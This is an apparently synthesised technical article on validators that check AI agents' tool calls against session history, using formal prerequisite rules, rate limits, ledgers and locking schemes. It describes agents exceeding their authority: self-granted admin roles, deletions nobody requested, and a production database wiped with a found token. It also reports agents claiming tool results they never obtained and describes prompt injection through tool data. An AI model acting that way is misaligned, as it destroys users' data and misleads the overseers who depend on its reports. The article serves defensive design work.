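# Checking AI Agents' Tool Calls Against Session History: Prerequisite Rules, Rate Limits and Escalation Detection

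## Why some tool calls can only be judged by what came before

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can act as well as answer. The model outputs a request for an action, such as looking up a customer or deleting a file. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a function's name and the arguments to run it with. Some tools only read data, but others move money or destroy records, so developers can add a second program that inspects each tool call before it runs and either allows or blocks it.

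The tool's name and arguments are often enough to decide whether to allow a call, but sometimes the decision depends on what happened earlier. Deleting a customer's account is routine if the customer has proved their identity and asked for the deletion, but it is a serious mistake if a stranger asked or nobody did. The call is identical in each case, so a check must look at earlier events to tell them apart. A check that does this is history-aware.

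### The agent loop and the validator

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the agent loop in some detail in *Sapien* because the system they built at Google has to hook into it. A control program called the harness gives the model its context, which contains the user's task and the earlier tool calls with their results. The model responds with either the next tool call or a decision that the task is complete. The validator, a program outside the model, decides whether a proposed call may run before the harness executes it.

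Sapien is one such validator. It installs the rules for the task in the harness when the user's request arrives, tests each proposed call against those rules and the record so far, and records the result after an allowed call returns. A plain filter could skip the recording, but a history-aware check needs it because the check works from the trace, the ordered record of calls, arguments, results and times. A trace covers one session, meaning the set of calls and messages that the validator counts as a single piece of work.

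The validator can allow a call, deny it, or hold it until a person decides. A denial need not end the work. Sapien tells the agent which argument failed and which test it failed, so that the agent can try something the rules permit. Holding a call is more burdensome because someone has to be available to answer. Tiffany and colleagues left this option out of their system because, they argue, it shifts the burden of enforcement onto that person. They suggest a separate confirmation policy for calls such as large wire transfers, where the need for human approval depends on how much risk the user tolerates, which the wording of the task does not reveal.

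Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a delayed operation may run after its approval is no longer valid. A validator that holds a call while waiting for an answer should therefore check the call again when the answer arrives, since the customer may have withdrawn the request or another process may have already completed it.

### Stateless and stateful checks

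A stateless check uses only the proposed call and its arguments. A stateful check also uses the trace or some other stored state, so it can give different verdicts on the same call at different times.

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who tells an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A stateless check can restrict it to those two tools, but the agent could still send any amount to any account. Fixed limits on the arguments would not help, because the right recipient and amount are unknown until the agent reads the transaction history. A stateful rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then permit a payment only if the recipient appears as a sender in last week's list and the amount appears there too.

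The state a check needs may also lie outside any one agent's calls. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, letting each buy one. Both stay within their own limit, but the user ends up with two items. A retry after a timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first attempt succeeded and only the acknowledgement was lost. Every credential is valid in both cases, but the check has no shared record of how much of the permission has already been used.

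Tiffany and colleagues compared stateful rules with a stateless list of permitted tools. They assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and checked whether the rules for a task would still allow some sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across 32 applications, the list ruled out 32.4% of 212 attacks, and Sapien's stateful rules ruled out 64.6%. On AgentDojo, where the tasks are short, the list ruled out 82.7 to 86.8% of attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien's rules ruled out 93.2 to 95.2%. A list of tools can do very little against the Toolathlon attacks because those attacks abuse tools that the task itself needs.

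The comparison probably overstates the role of history, though. The list ignored arguments altogether, so some of Sapien's lead will come from ordinary limits on arguments, such as allowing the agent to write to only one file, which can be checked without the trace. Stateless checks are also simple. If a support desk never has to delete accounts, the best rule is to withhold the deletion tool.

### One session, four checks

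In an invented session, a customer, C17, contacts a support desk that sometimes has to delete accounts. Within 44 seconds, the AI agent proposes eight calls. The company has given each call a danger level based on the harm it could do, from 0 for a read to 4 for an irreversible deletion.

| Time | Call | Danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | find_customer(C17) | 0 |
| 5 s | verify_identity(C17), successful | 1 |
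| 9 s | read_orders(C17) | 0 |
| 30 s | grant_role(agent, records_admin) | 3 |
| 34 s | export_records(C17) | 2 |
| 38 s | delete_account(C18) | 4 |
| 41 s | delete_account(C19) | 4 |
| 44 s | delete_account(C20) | 4 |

The first three calls are ordinary support work. At 30 s the agent makes itself a records administrator, and shortly afterwards it deletes the accounts of three customers who were not part of the conversation. On its own, delete_account(C18) is a well-formed call to a tool the agent is allowed to use. It differs from a proper delete_account(C17) by one digit, and a validator can detect the problem only if it has a record of whose identity the agent checked at 5 s.

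So the company needs a stateful check, and the table below compares several. The first two are prerequisite rules, which allow a call only if a stated earlier event is in the trace. The two-a-minute cap is a rate limit. The last is a cluster rule, which fires when several calls with a high danger level occur close together. The table shows the verdict of each check working alone, assuming the agent goes on to propose the same calls after a denial.

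| Check | Delete C18 (38 s) | Delete C19 (41 s) | Delete C20 (44 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some verification happened earlier | allow | allow | allow |
| This customer passed verification | deny | deny | deny |
| At most two deletions a minute | allow | allow | deny |
| Deny the third call of level 3 or more in 60 s | allow | deny | deny |

Four reasonable-sounding checks produce four different outcomes, with between zero and three accounts lost. The check "some verification happened earlier" is satisfied by the call at 5 s, even though that call verified a different customer. Because this check considers the order of calls but ignores their arguments, it would let the agent delete every account in the database after verifying one customer's identity. Requiring the verification to match the customer in the proposed call closes that gap.

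The rate limit uses no information about customers, so it would treat three properly requested deletions the same way. It stops the deletion of C20 only because two other deletions came first. The cluster rule acts one call sooner because it also counts the role grant at 30 s, which makes the deletion of C19 the third dangerous call in eleven seconds. But any rule that depends on a count must let earlier calls through, and here those include the deletion of an account that nobody can restore.

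None of the four checks stops the role grant. The prerequisite rules and the rate limit apply only to deletions, and the cluster rule has no earlier event to combine with the grant. The strictest check is also not always the best. Suppose that C18, C19 and C20 were test accounts and a manager had told the agent to delete them. The rule "this customer passed verification" would then block three legitimate deletions, and only another event, the manager's instruction, would show that they were legitimate.

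### Where harmful calls come from

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document for a web-browsing agent, lists three areas of risk: harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections. Any of them could produce the eight calls at the support desk.

The agent may have mistaken three strangers' accounts for duplicates of C17's and tried to tidy them up. Agents do improvise like this without any attacker. Tiffany and colleagues mention one that failed to find something on a website, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Another possible cause is prompt injection, which is text in data the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker could have typed such text into the order note that the agent read at 9 s. Or C17 may have been a real customer who passed verification honestly and asked the agent to remove three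 other people's accounts, in which case the fault lies in the agent doing what its user wanted.

The calls have the same order, targets and timing in each case, so a rule about order or timing gives the same result whatever the cause. The source of the rule does matter, however. Sapien generates its rules from the user's own request, and Tiffany and colleagues state that it does not assess whether the request is benign. If C17 asks for the deletion of C18, rules written to fit that request may permit it. A rule the company set beforehand, that an account can be deleted only if its customer has passed verification, protects against a malicious user, a confused agent and a hijacked agent.

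Another defence is to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among Operator's safeguards. In the document for a later version of Operator, which ran on the o3 model, OpenAI says it aims to have the model itself ask the user. That depends on the model recognising when it should ask. A validator that holds every deletion for confirmation does not rely on the model to do this.

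### A production database deleted in one call

On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command. The command deleted the volume, which held live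 data, in nine seconds.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side. The request carried a valid token, and Railway's interface ran it as it would have run the same command from any deployment script. The check was stateless and worked as designed. Crane writes that every Railway token has effectively unlimited power; Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's interface failed to make the choice obvious. Their accounts of the damage also differ, mostly because Crane was working from a three-month-old backup when he wrote, and Railway later recovered the data.

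Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody asked the agent to delete that volume. The agent said the same in the "confession" it generated when Crane asked it to explain itself, although text that a model generates afterwards is poor evidence of why it acted. A validator would not need the confession, because it could search the trace for a user message or an approval that named the volume, find none, and hold the call.

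The other candidate is a lookup of the volume's environment. In its explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A rule could require the lookup before a deletion, but it would also have to check the result. If the lookup returns "production", the deletion should still fail the check, even though the two calls came in the right order.

Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit on destructive operations, but a limit would not have prevented this single deletion, because any limit that allows deletions allows the first one. By Crane's account, the agent already had written instructions to avoid destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but no program enforced those instructions.

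A validator next to the agent would have had access to the conversation, but it would also have had to recognise the deletion from the text of a command. Instead of calling a tool named delete_volume, the agent ran a general command that sent a web request containing the word "volumeDelete". Railway could see the operation but not the conversation, so it could not know whether anyone had asked for the deletion. Tiffany and colleagues met the same difficulty in their Toolathlon tests. They switched off the tool that runs arbitrary Python, and required Sapien's rules to restrict which terminal commands the agent could run.

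Railway's own remedy, which doesn't rely on session history, is to keep deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its dashboard already were. That delay would have reduced this incident to an inconvenience. Narrower tokens are a less certain remedy, because most of the scopes Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works (one workspace, one project, one environment) but not which operations it can perform. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the volume.

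A user's request to delete something does not always show that a particular deletion is safe. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it destroyed the site's live systems, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish live resources from disposable ones. The job apparently included deleting duplicates, so a rule that checked only whether the user wanted something deleted might well have allowed the command. The rule needed to check whether the agent had compared the resources to be deleted with those in use earlier in the session.

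## The record a history check reads

The rule "this customer passed verification" works only if the trace holds the right details about the verification. At the support desk, the entry for the call at 5 s might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | support agent | Another agent's calls look like this one's |
| Session | case 4471 | A verification from an unrelated case counts |
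| Tool | verify_identity | Any call could pass for a verification |
| Arguments | C17 | Verifying C17 unlocks C18 |
| Result | details match | A mismatch looks like a match |
| Success | yes | A call that crashed counts as done |
| Time | 5 s | The validator cannot order or count calls |
| Validator's decision | allow | A blocked call counts as done |

A prerequisite rule has to look at the decision, the success flag and the result, because they can disagree. The validator can allow a call that then times out. A call can also run without an error, and so be flagged as a success, but return "details do not match" because the customer failed verification.

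*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that several agents share. Each event lists the session, agent, channel, type of action, target, content, origin of the data, further context and time. It has no result field because the action has not run yet. OpenAgentFlow collects values from tool results as separate observations and keeps its decisions in an audit record. A full entry therefore takes at least two writes, one before the call and one after.

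### Why the chat transcript is a poor record

The harness already keeps the chat transcript and feeds it back to the model at each turn. Letting the validator search it would save work, but the transcript contains both records of what programs did and text the model wrote.

A model can write "identity verified" without calling a tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of traces. The harness caused much of this because, when a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, it accepted the answer and never ran the tool. A search of such a transcript would find a request for verification and a report of success, although no verification took place.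 Gurram tested older models such as GPT-4o in a single harness, so the rates may not carry over to other systems, but any harness with the same parsing rule could make the same error.

Agents also invent results when a tool fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs, and 6 to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response signals the failure, and that agents given an explicit signal report it honestly. The success flag in the trace should therefore come from the program that ran the tool.

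An agent can include invented facts in later tool calls. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it, then entered two flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed". The calendar calls were real, so even a perfect trace would contain the word "confirmed". But the word would appear in the arguments of a calendar call, which would not satisfy a rule that requires a booking result.

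Long sessions add another problem because the harness usually replaces older turns with a model-written summary, a step called compaction, when a transcript approaches the model's size limit. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was still in the transcript, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. In a follow-up with one of the models, GLM-5.1, the violation rate was 60% when Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand and zero when Chen put it back.

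Compaction can drop user instructions in the same way. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduces ConPACT, a test suite of side constraints that users attach to their tasks. In one example, the summary drops the constraint and restates the task only as deleting promotional and spam emails. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compactors kept an average of only 17% of user constraints on ConPACT. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

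These experiments measured lost instructions. Summaries seem to preserve the state of a task better than its rules, so a summary might well keep the fact that C17 passed verification. But some checks look for the user's instruction itself. If a summary drops that instruction, *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect the error from the compacted text alone. A validator should therefore keep its own uncompacted copy of the session history.

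The transcript also includes whatever the tools returned. If the order note at 9 s reads "C18 verified by phone", a text search for a verification of C18 will match it. A structured trace stores the same words, but as part of the result of read_orders, so a rule that requires a successful call to verify_identity will not match them. OpenAgentFlow similarly disregards an agent's own statements about where a value came from and relies on what its tool wrappers observed. It passed 19 of 20 tests of this behavior, which included forged and missing statements.

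### LedgerAgent's separate record

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) compares customer-service agents with and without a record outside the transcript. This ledger stores each record a tool returns at a fixed address, so order 1234 is always at orders.1234. Ordinary code, not a model, fills the ledger, and only from successful calls that read data. A refund call changes data, so the agent has to read the order again before the ledger shows its new status.

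The harness shows the model the ledger at every turn, and a gate checks each data-changing call against it. The gate can allow the call, send it back with the rule it broke, or refuse it. In one test, a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The agent agreed and the customer confirmed. The Mastercard was a valid card on the customer's profile, but the ledger showed that the customer had paid for the order with a gift card, and the shop refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate sent the call back, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second attempt went through.

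The table gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task, first for the standard agent and then with the ledger.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 15.0 → 25.0 |
| GLM-5 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 20.0 → 27.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 | 18.8 → 28.8 |

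The average success rate across the four domains rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose by 5.6 to 8.3 points, so the ledger also made the agents more consistent.

Telecom results got worse for all three models. Telecom is the only domain where the simulated customer can also change the shared data, so a ledger of what the agent last read goes out of date as soon as the customer changes a setting. This may explain the drop, but Uddin and colleagues do not show that it does. They attribute 98.7% of the remaining telecom failures to actions the agent never took. They also report better results on the telecom tasks that change data, which is hard to reconcile with the overall decline.

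The experiment is better evidence about keeping an agent organised than about stopping harmful calls. Telehealth improved even without the gate, so showing the model a tidy record seems to help by itself, although 20 tasks is a small sample. The benchmark had no attackers, and its score counts completed tasks rather than blocked violations.

A ledger of current facts can also leave out information that a later decision needs. *ResidualAuth* (2026) shows that two histories can lead to the same current permissions but require opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. Suppose one agent can read a file because Alice shared it, and another can read it because Alice and Bob each did. If Alice withdraws her permission, only the first agent should lose access. If the ledger records only that both agents have access, a check can't determine which one should lose it.

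### One effect under several names

An agent can delete an account by calling delete_account, running a database command in a terminal or clicking a button on an administration page. A limit that counts only calls to delete_account misses the other two methods. The validator therefore has to translate each action into a common event type, such as "delete, account, C18", before it applies its rules.

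*AIRGuard* (2026) translates a call into four parts: a capability from a fixed list, a target, an expected effect, and the resource whose content most directly led the agent to propose the call. OpenAgentFlow has a translator for each channel agents act through, including screen clicks and API calls. If the validator allows an action, it runs as usual in its original format.

The translator has to work out what an action will do. The command `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE id = 'C18'` is easy to classify, but `python cleanup.py` doesn't show what the script contains. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of a git commit that a check on tool calls misses because it is inside a script the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane enforces its rules in the operating system, where the programs that a script starts are also visible.

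A failed translation affects later checks as well as the current one. If the validator records a deletion as "run script", it doesn't apply the deletion rule to that call, and every later count of deletions is one too low. If it fails to recognise a verification, it will block a legitimate deletion afterwards.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes rejecting any action that its translator marks as unknown, ambiguous or malformed. It treats two actions as equivalent only if they would change the protected state in the same way, and developers must supply and audit that correspondence for each family of effects. This approach suits a support desk with a dozen tools, but a coding agent does much of its work through a terminal, where the same policy would probably block many ordinary commands.

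Chen and colleagues tested OpenAgentFlow on 300 cases of their own. It blocked 95.35% of the actions it should have blocked and 7.81% of those it should have allowed. The errors were concentrated in sensitive values disguised to evade matching and harmless identifiers that resembled sensitive values. AgentSpec, an existing rule system, handled 279 cases correctly, against OpenAgentFlow's 282, when the researchers gave it the session's translated events in order. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a shared history, whichever system reads it.

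OpenAgentFlow made the right decision on 97.62% of the 1,220 proposed tool calls in AgentDojo-Traj, a public dataset, although it passed 502 of the calls to a language model for the final judgement. It did less well in live use on an emulated Android phone, where it blocked 82.50% of attacks in the 98 runs that produced a usable trace.

### Where a session begins and ends

Every rule about what happened "earlier in the session" depends on where the session starts. OpenAgentFlow treats each user task as one session, whichever agents and applications take part, so it can follow a phone number from one agent's contacts lookup to another agent's email.

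A company could also define a session as one chat, one login or one working day. If sessions are too short, an agent can spread its deletions over several chats without ever reaching the limit. A customer who passed verification in the morning still counts as verified in the afternoon if sessions are too long, even though somebody else may be typing by then. No single boundary suits every rule, because verification should expire with the conversation but a customer's refund history has to outlast it. A compaction or a restart of the agent should not begin a new session, because the same work continues.

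Agents can also hand parts of a task to sub-agents. A sub-agent needs its own name in the trace, but it should share its parent's session. Otherwise the parent's verification of C17 would not count when the sub-agent deletes the account, and the validator could not add up both agents' deletions.

A sub-agent that shares its parent's history may still have fewer rights than its parent. Under the rules in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a sub-agent's permissions, expiry time and budget cannot exceed its parent's, and the record includes the chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also narrows permissions at each handover, and it checks new actions against earlier ones because steps that are harmless on their own can be unsafe together.

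If the parent tells its sub-agent that C18 is verified, the validator still has to find the verification in the trace, because a message from the parent is not evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating an upstream agent's output as proof of authorisation.

Sub-agents can keep running after their parent has stopped, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, or after it has changed the plan, according to Zhou and Zhang. When a session ends, stopping the parent should therefore also stop its sub-agents, and the validator should refuse any call that still arrives under the closed session.

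### Assembling a history from parallel agents

If every call passes through one validator, the validator can number the calls. Agents that run on different machines and exchange messages are harder to follow, because each agent has only part of the history and messages can arrive late or out of order.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) deals with this case using a logic that expresses conditions on the events an agent could know about when it makes a decision. In Bollig's example, a TestRunner agent tests a code change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer merges it if both have approved that version and the Committer has received no later bad news.

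To work out what the Committer could know, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter per agent. It follows these steps:

1. At each event of its own, including sending or receiving a message, the agent adds one to its own counter.
2. It attaches its clock to every message, along with the latest facts it has about each agent.
3. On receiving a message, it compares the two clocks. Wherever the sender's counter is higher, it copies that counter and the facts that go with it. It then adds one to its own counter for the receipt.

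This example omits the Security agent and writes each clock as [TestRunner, Committer]. The TestRunner records a pass at [1, 0] and sends a report at [2, 0]. The Committer receives it and moves to [2, 1]. Meanwhile, another test fails at [3, 0], and the TestRunner sends a second report at [4, 0]. That report is still in transit when the Committer decides whether to merge at [2, 2]. The Committer's record includes the TestRunner's first two events, the pass and the sending of the first report, but not the failure, so it merges. If the reports had arrived in reverse order, the Committer would have kept the failure, because the older report's counter of 2 is lower than the 4 it already had.

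Bollig proves that each agent's local calculation gives the same answer as the full pattern of events and messages would. In the code-review example, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. The overhead grows with the number of agents. In a separate test, the added data rose from 1.1 KB per message with 2 agents to 17.0 KB with 32.

In the example, though, the Committer merges code that has already failed a test. This is correct by Bollig's definition, since the Committer could not have known about the failure. Merging failed code is tolerable if someone can undo the merge. For a deletion or a payment, it is safer to read the current state just before acting, but the state can still change between the read and the action.

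### Two transfers of 60

Suppose a team has a spending limit of 100 and has spent nothing when two agents each propose a transfer of 60 at almost the same moment.

| Step | Transfer A | Transfer B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 0 + 60 is within 100, allow | | 0 |
| 2 | | Check: 0 + 60 is within 100, allow | 0 |
| 3 | Send 60 | | 60 |
| 4 | | Send 60 | 120 |

Both checks used an accurate record and applied the rule correctly, but the team still overspent by 20 because the second approval was out of date by the time its transfer ran. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization. Prerequisite rules have the same weakness, since C17 could withdraw the request between the check and the deletion.

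The fix is to check the limit and record the transfer in one indivisible step. Transfer A locks the budget, reads 0, records its 60 and releases the lock. Transfer B waits for the lock, reads 60, and fails because its own 60 would bring the total to 120, which is over the limit.

The simplest version uses one lock for everything, but then a transfer by the sales team has to wait for an unrelated transfer by the research team. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, locks only what a decision depends on. The developers of each tool declare which shared facts it reads or changes, such as the research team's budget. When a request arrives, MasuGate works out which facts the rules and the tool involve, locks those, and applies the rules to the current values. If the rules allow the transfer, MasuGate records the transfer and the new total in the same database transaction before releasing the locks, rather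 than giving the agent a permission it could use later.

In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Uncoordinated checks let through 79.4 on average, and Cedar, an established policy engine, let through 80.8. The excess came from the setup, not from a fault in Cedar, which received the budget figure with each request and had no control over what happened afterwards. MasuGate allowed exactly 50, as did a single global lock.

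With 32 clients and transfers spread over 16 budgets, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second when there was no extra work, about 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an additional 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the global lock handled 52.7.

The gap between check and action becomes much longer when a person has to approve the call. Checking again after the approval prevents overspending, but the approval may be useless by then. In Peng and Wu's test with competing transfers on the same budget, every pending approval failed the second check. MasuGate can instead reserve the money when the request goes to the approver, so other agents see only 40 left. In the same test, this preserved every approval, but reserving the money slowed other work. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate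 only checked again.

Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing process with shared budgets and stock, using scripted agents rather than a language model. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Its built-in cost guard kept daily costs within limits, but its decisions about team budgets and stock went out of date. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid. Peng and Wu made half the traffic compete for the same few teams and items, so an ordinary company should see fewer such errors.

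The guarantee holds only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate. An administrator who edits the database directly can invalidate a decision. Payments through an outside bank are harder to cover because the bank's system cannot take part in the company's database transaction. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money first, sending the payment with an identifier that prevents duplicates, and settling the reservation once the outcome is known. They leave the design and testing of this procedure to future work.

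## Prerequisite rules: requiring one event before another

An employee told to "verify the customer before deleting the account" will assume that the verification must be for the same customer, must have succeeded, and must be recent enough to trust. A validator checks only the conditions written into its rule. One way to find the missing conditions is to start with a rule that checks only the order of the two calls and try it on the support-desk session, in which the agent verified C17 at 5 s and proposed to delete C18, C19 and C20 at 38, 41 and 44 s.

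### A notation for the past

Past-time temporal logic is a notation for statements about what has happened so far. It suits a validator, which has to decide before a call runs and can't wait to see what follows. For the same reason, Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, a software library that turns such formulas into running monitors, allows only operators that look backwards. Two of them are enough for most prerequisite rules:

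- `once P` is true if P is true now or was true at any earlier moment.
- `A since B` is true if B was true at some moment and A has stayed true from then until now.

The validator doesn't have to search the whole trace to evaluate them. It can work out each value from the latest event and the value it stored before:

```
once P     =  P now, or (once P) at the previous event
A since B  =  B now, or (A now and (A since B) at the previous event)
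```

Each operator therefore needs only one stored true-or-false value, however long the session gets. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that plain past-time logic has no arithmetic, so expressing a rate over a rolling window requires a richer language or a special encoding.

### Order, customer and result

The bare order rule allows a deletion only if some verification happened earlier. The arrow in the formula means "only if".

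```
delete → once verify

on verify_identity(c):   seen = true
on delete_account(c):    allow if seen
```

The validator stores a single value, `seen`, which becomes true at 5 s, so all three deletions pass.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a validator built from a company's written procedures, expresses the same kind of rule looking forward in time, as "no deletion *weak until* a verification". Unlike an ordinary "until", "weak until" doesn't require a verification to happen eventually. If nobody is ever verified, deletions stay forbidden for the whole session.

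The next version requires the verification and the deletion to concern the same customer:

```
for every customer c:   delete(c) → once verify(c)

on verify_identity(c):   seen.add(c)
on delete_account(c):    allow if c is in seen
```

The validator now stores a set of customers. The set contains only C17, so the validator denies all three deletions. Linking two calls like this is called binding their arguments. The validator needs no customer list in advance because it can add each customer when their number first appears. Anand and colleagues use the same technique for travel bookings, where an agent has to check the distance before booking. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal.

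Sometimes the prerequisite call and the call that depends on it have no argument in common. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop whose customers identify themselves by email address and then ask about an order number. The rule checks whether the customer number returned by the email lookup matches the order's owner in the shop's database. The trace may not contain the owner, so the validator must also be able to query the database.

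The same-customer rule still accepts a failed attempt. If the agent tried to verify C18 at 36 s and the details didn't match, the rule would allow the deletion at 38 s. The validator should wait for the result:

```
for every customer c:   delete(c) → once verified(c)

on a result of verify_identity(c):   if it is "details match": passed.add(c)
on delete_account(c):                allow if c is in passed
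```

Here `verified(c)` means the tool returned a match. The validator still stores a set of customers, but updates the set after the call returns instead of when it allows the call.

Testing for the good result is safer than excluding a bad one. Part of Kamath and colleagues' rule requires the lookup's output to differ from "Error: user not found", and a timeout message would pass that test. The full rule is still sound because it also requires the output to equal the order owner's customer number, which no error message does. In their language, a rule can refer only to the results of earlier calls, because the call being checked has not run yet.

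### Evidence that expires, runs out or loses its value

A verification shows who was typing at the time. The next version accepts it for 300 seconds:

```
for every customer c:   delete(c) → once[within 300 s] verified(c)

on "details match" for c at time t:   last_pass[c] = t
on delete_account(c) at time t:       allow if last_pass[c] exists
                                      and t − last_pass[c] ≤ 300
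```

The validator now stores the time each customer passed verification. C17 passed at 5 s, so the agent can delete C17's account until 305 s, but a deletion at 400 s would need a new verification. The 300-second limit is arbitrary, and a company would choose its own based on how soon somebody else might take over the conversation.

A time limit in Reelay can fail without an error message in two ways. One mode measures time in steps between messages, so "300" would mean 300 events, which could take hours in a slow session. Reelay also keeps a field's last value until a message changes it. If the trace contains `verified: true` once and never resets the field, the monitor treats C17 as freshly verified at every later event, and the limit never expires.

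Even a recent verification may have already served its purpose. Suppose the agent deletes C17's account at 60 s, and the customer regrets it and opens a new account under the old number. At 100 s the agent repeats an earlier step and proposes the deletion again. The verification is only 95 seconds old, so the time limit allows it. To require one verification per deletion, the validator has to clear the evidence once a deletion has used it:

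```
for every customer c:
    delete(c) → (not deleted(c)) since[within 300 s] verified(c)

add:  on a completed deletion of c:   remove last_pass[c]
```

The rule requires that the customer passed verification within the last 300 seconds and that no deletion of that customer's account has run since then. The second condition will seldom matter for account deletions, but it matters for refunds because every repeated refund costs money.

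The formula uses `delete(c)` for the proposed call and `deleted(c)` for the completed one. With a single event for both, the validator would deny every deletion, because "no deletion since the verification" becomes false as soon as the agent proposes one. Ulus solves a similar problem with a further operator, `pre`, which gives the value at the previous event. His example is an alarm for a door that someone has left open:

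```
{warn} -> not(pre({open} since {warn}))
```

The system may issue a warning only if the door has closed since the last warning, which limits it to one warning per opening. But `pre` only makes sense when time moves in steps, so it works poorly with a limit in seconds. Recording proposals and completions as separate events avoids this problem.

The validator also needs a policy for when to treat a verification as used. If it removes the verification entry when the deletion completes, a second deletion proposed in the meantime can use the same verification. If it removes the entry when it allows the call, a crash before the deletion completes forces the customer to verify again. As a compromise, the validator can reserve the verification when it allows the call and make it available again only if the deletion certainly failed.

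The last addition deals with later events that undermine the evidence. If somebody changes C17's email address at 50 s, the earlier verification may no longer justify deleting the account at 60 s.

```
for every customer c:
    delete(c) → (not deleted(c) and not email_changed(c))
                since[within 300 s] verified(c)

add:  on a completed change_email(c):   remove last_pass[c]
```

The stored state is the same as before, but one more event clears it. A withdrawn request or a handover of the conversation to another person could clear it too. The company should also decide whether a failed verification cancels an earlier success, because the pseudocode leaves the old success in place.

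An intruder could still get around this rule by changing the email address at 50 s, passing a new verification at 55 s with a code sent to that address, and having the account deleted at 60 s. The email change cancels the earlier verification, but it also lets the intruder pass the new one. To prevent this, the trace must record how the customer passed verification, so that the validator can refuse a code sent to an address added only seconds earlier.

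The table shows how each version handles five proposed deletions. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. All six versions allow an ordinary deletion of C17's account at 60 s.

| Rule | C18, never verified | C18, failed verification | C17, 395 s after passing | C17, second deletion | C17, after email change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some verification earlier | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
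| Same customer | deny | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Successful result | deny | deny | allow | allow | allow |
| Within 300 s | deny | deny | deny | allow | allow |
| One per deletion | deny | deny | deny | deny | allow |
| Cancelled by email change | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |

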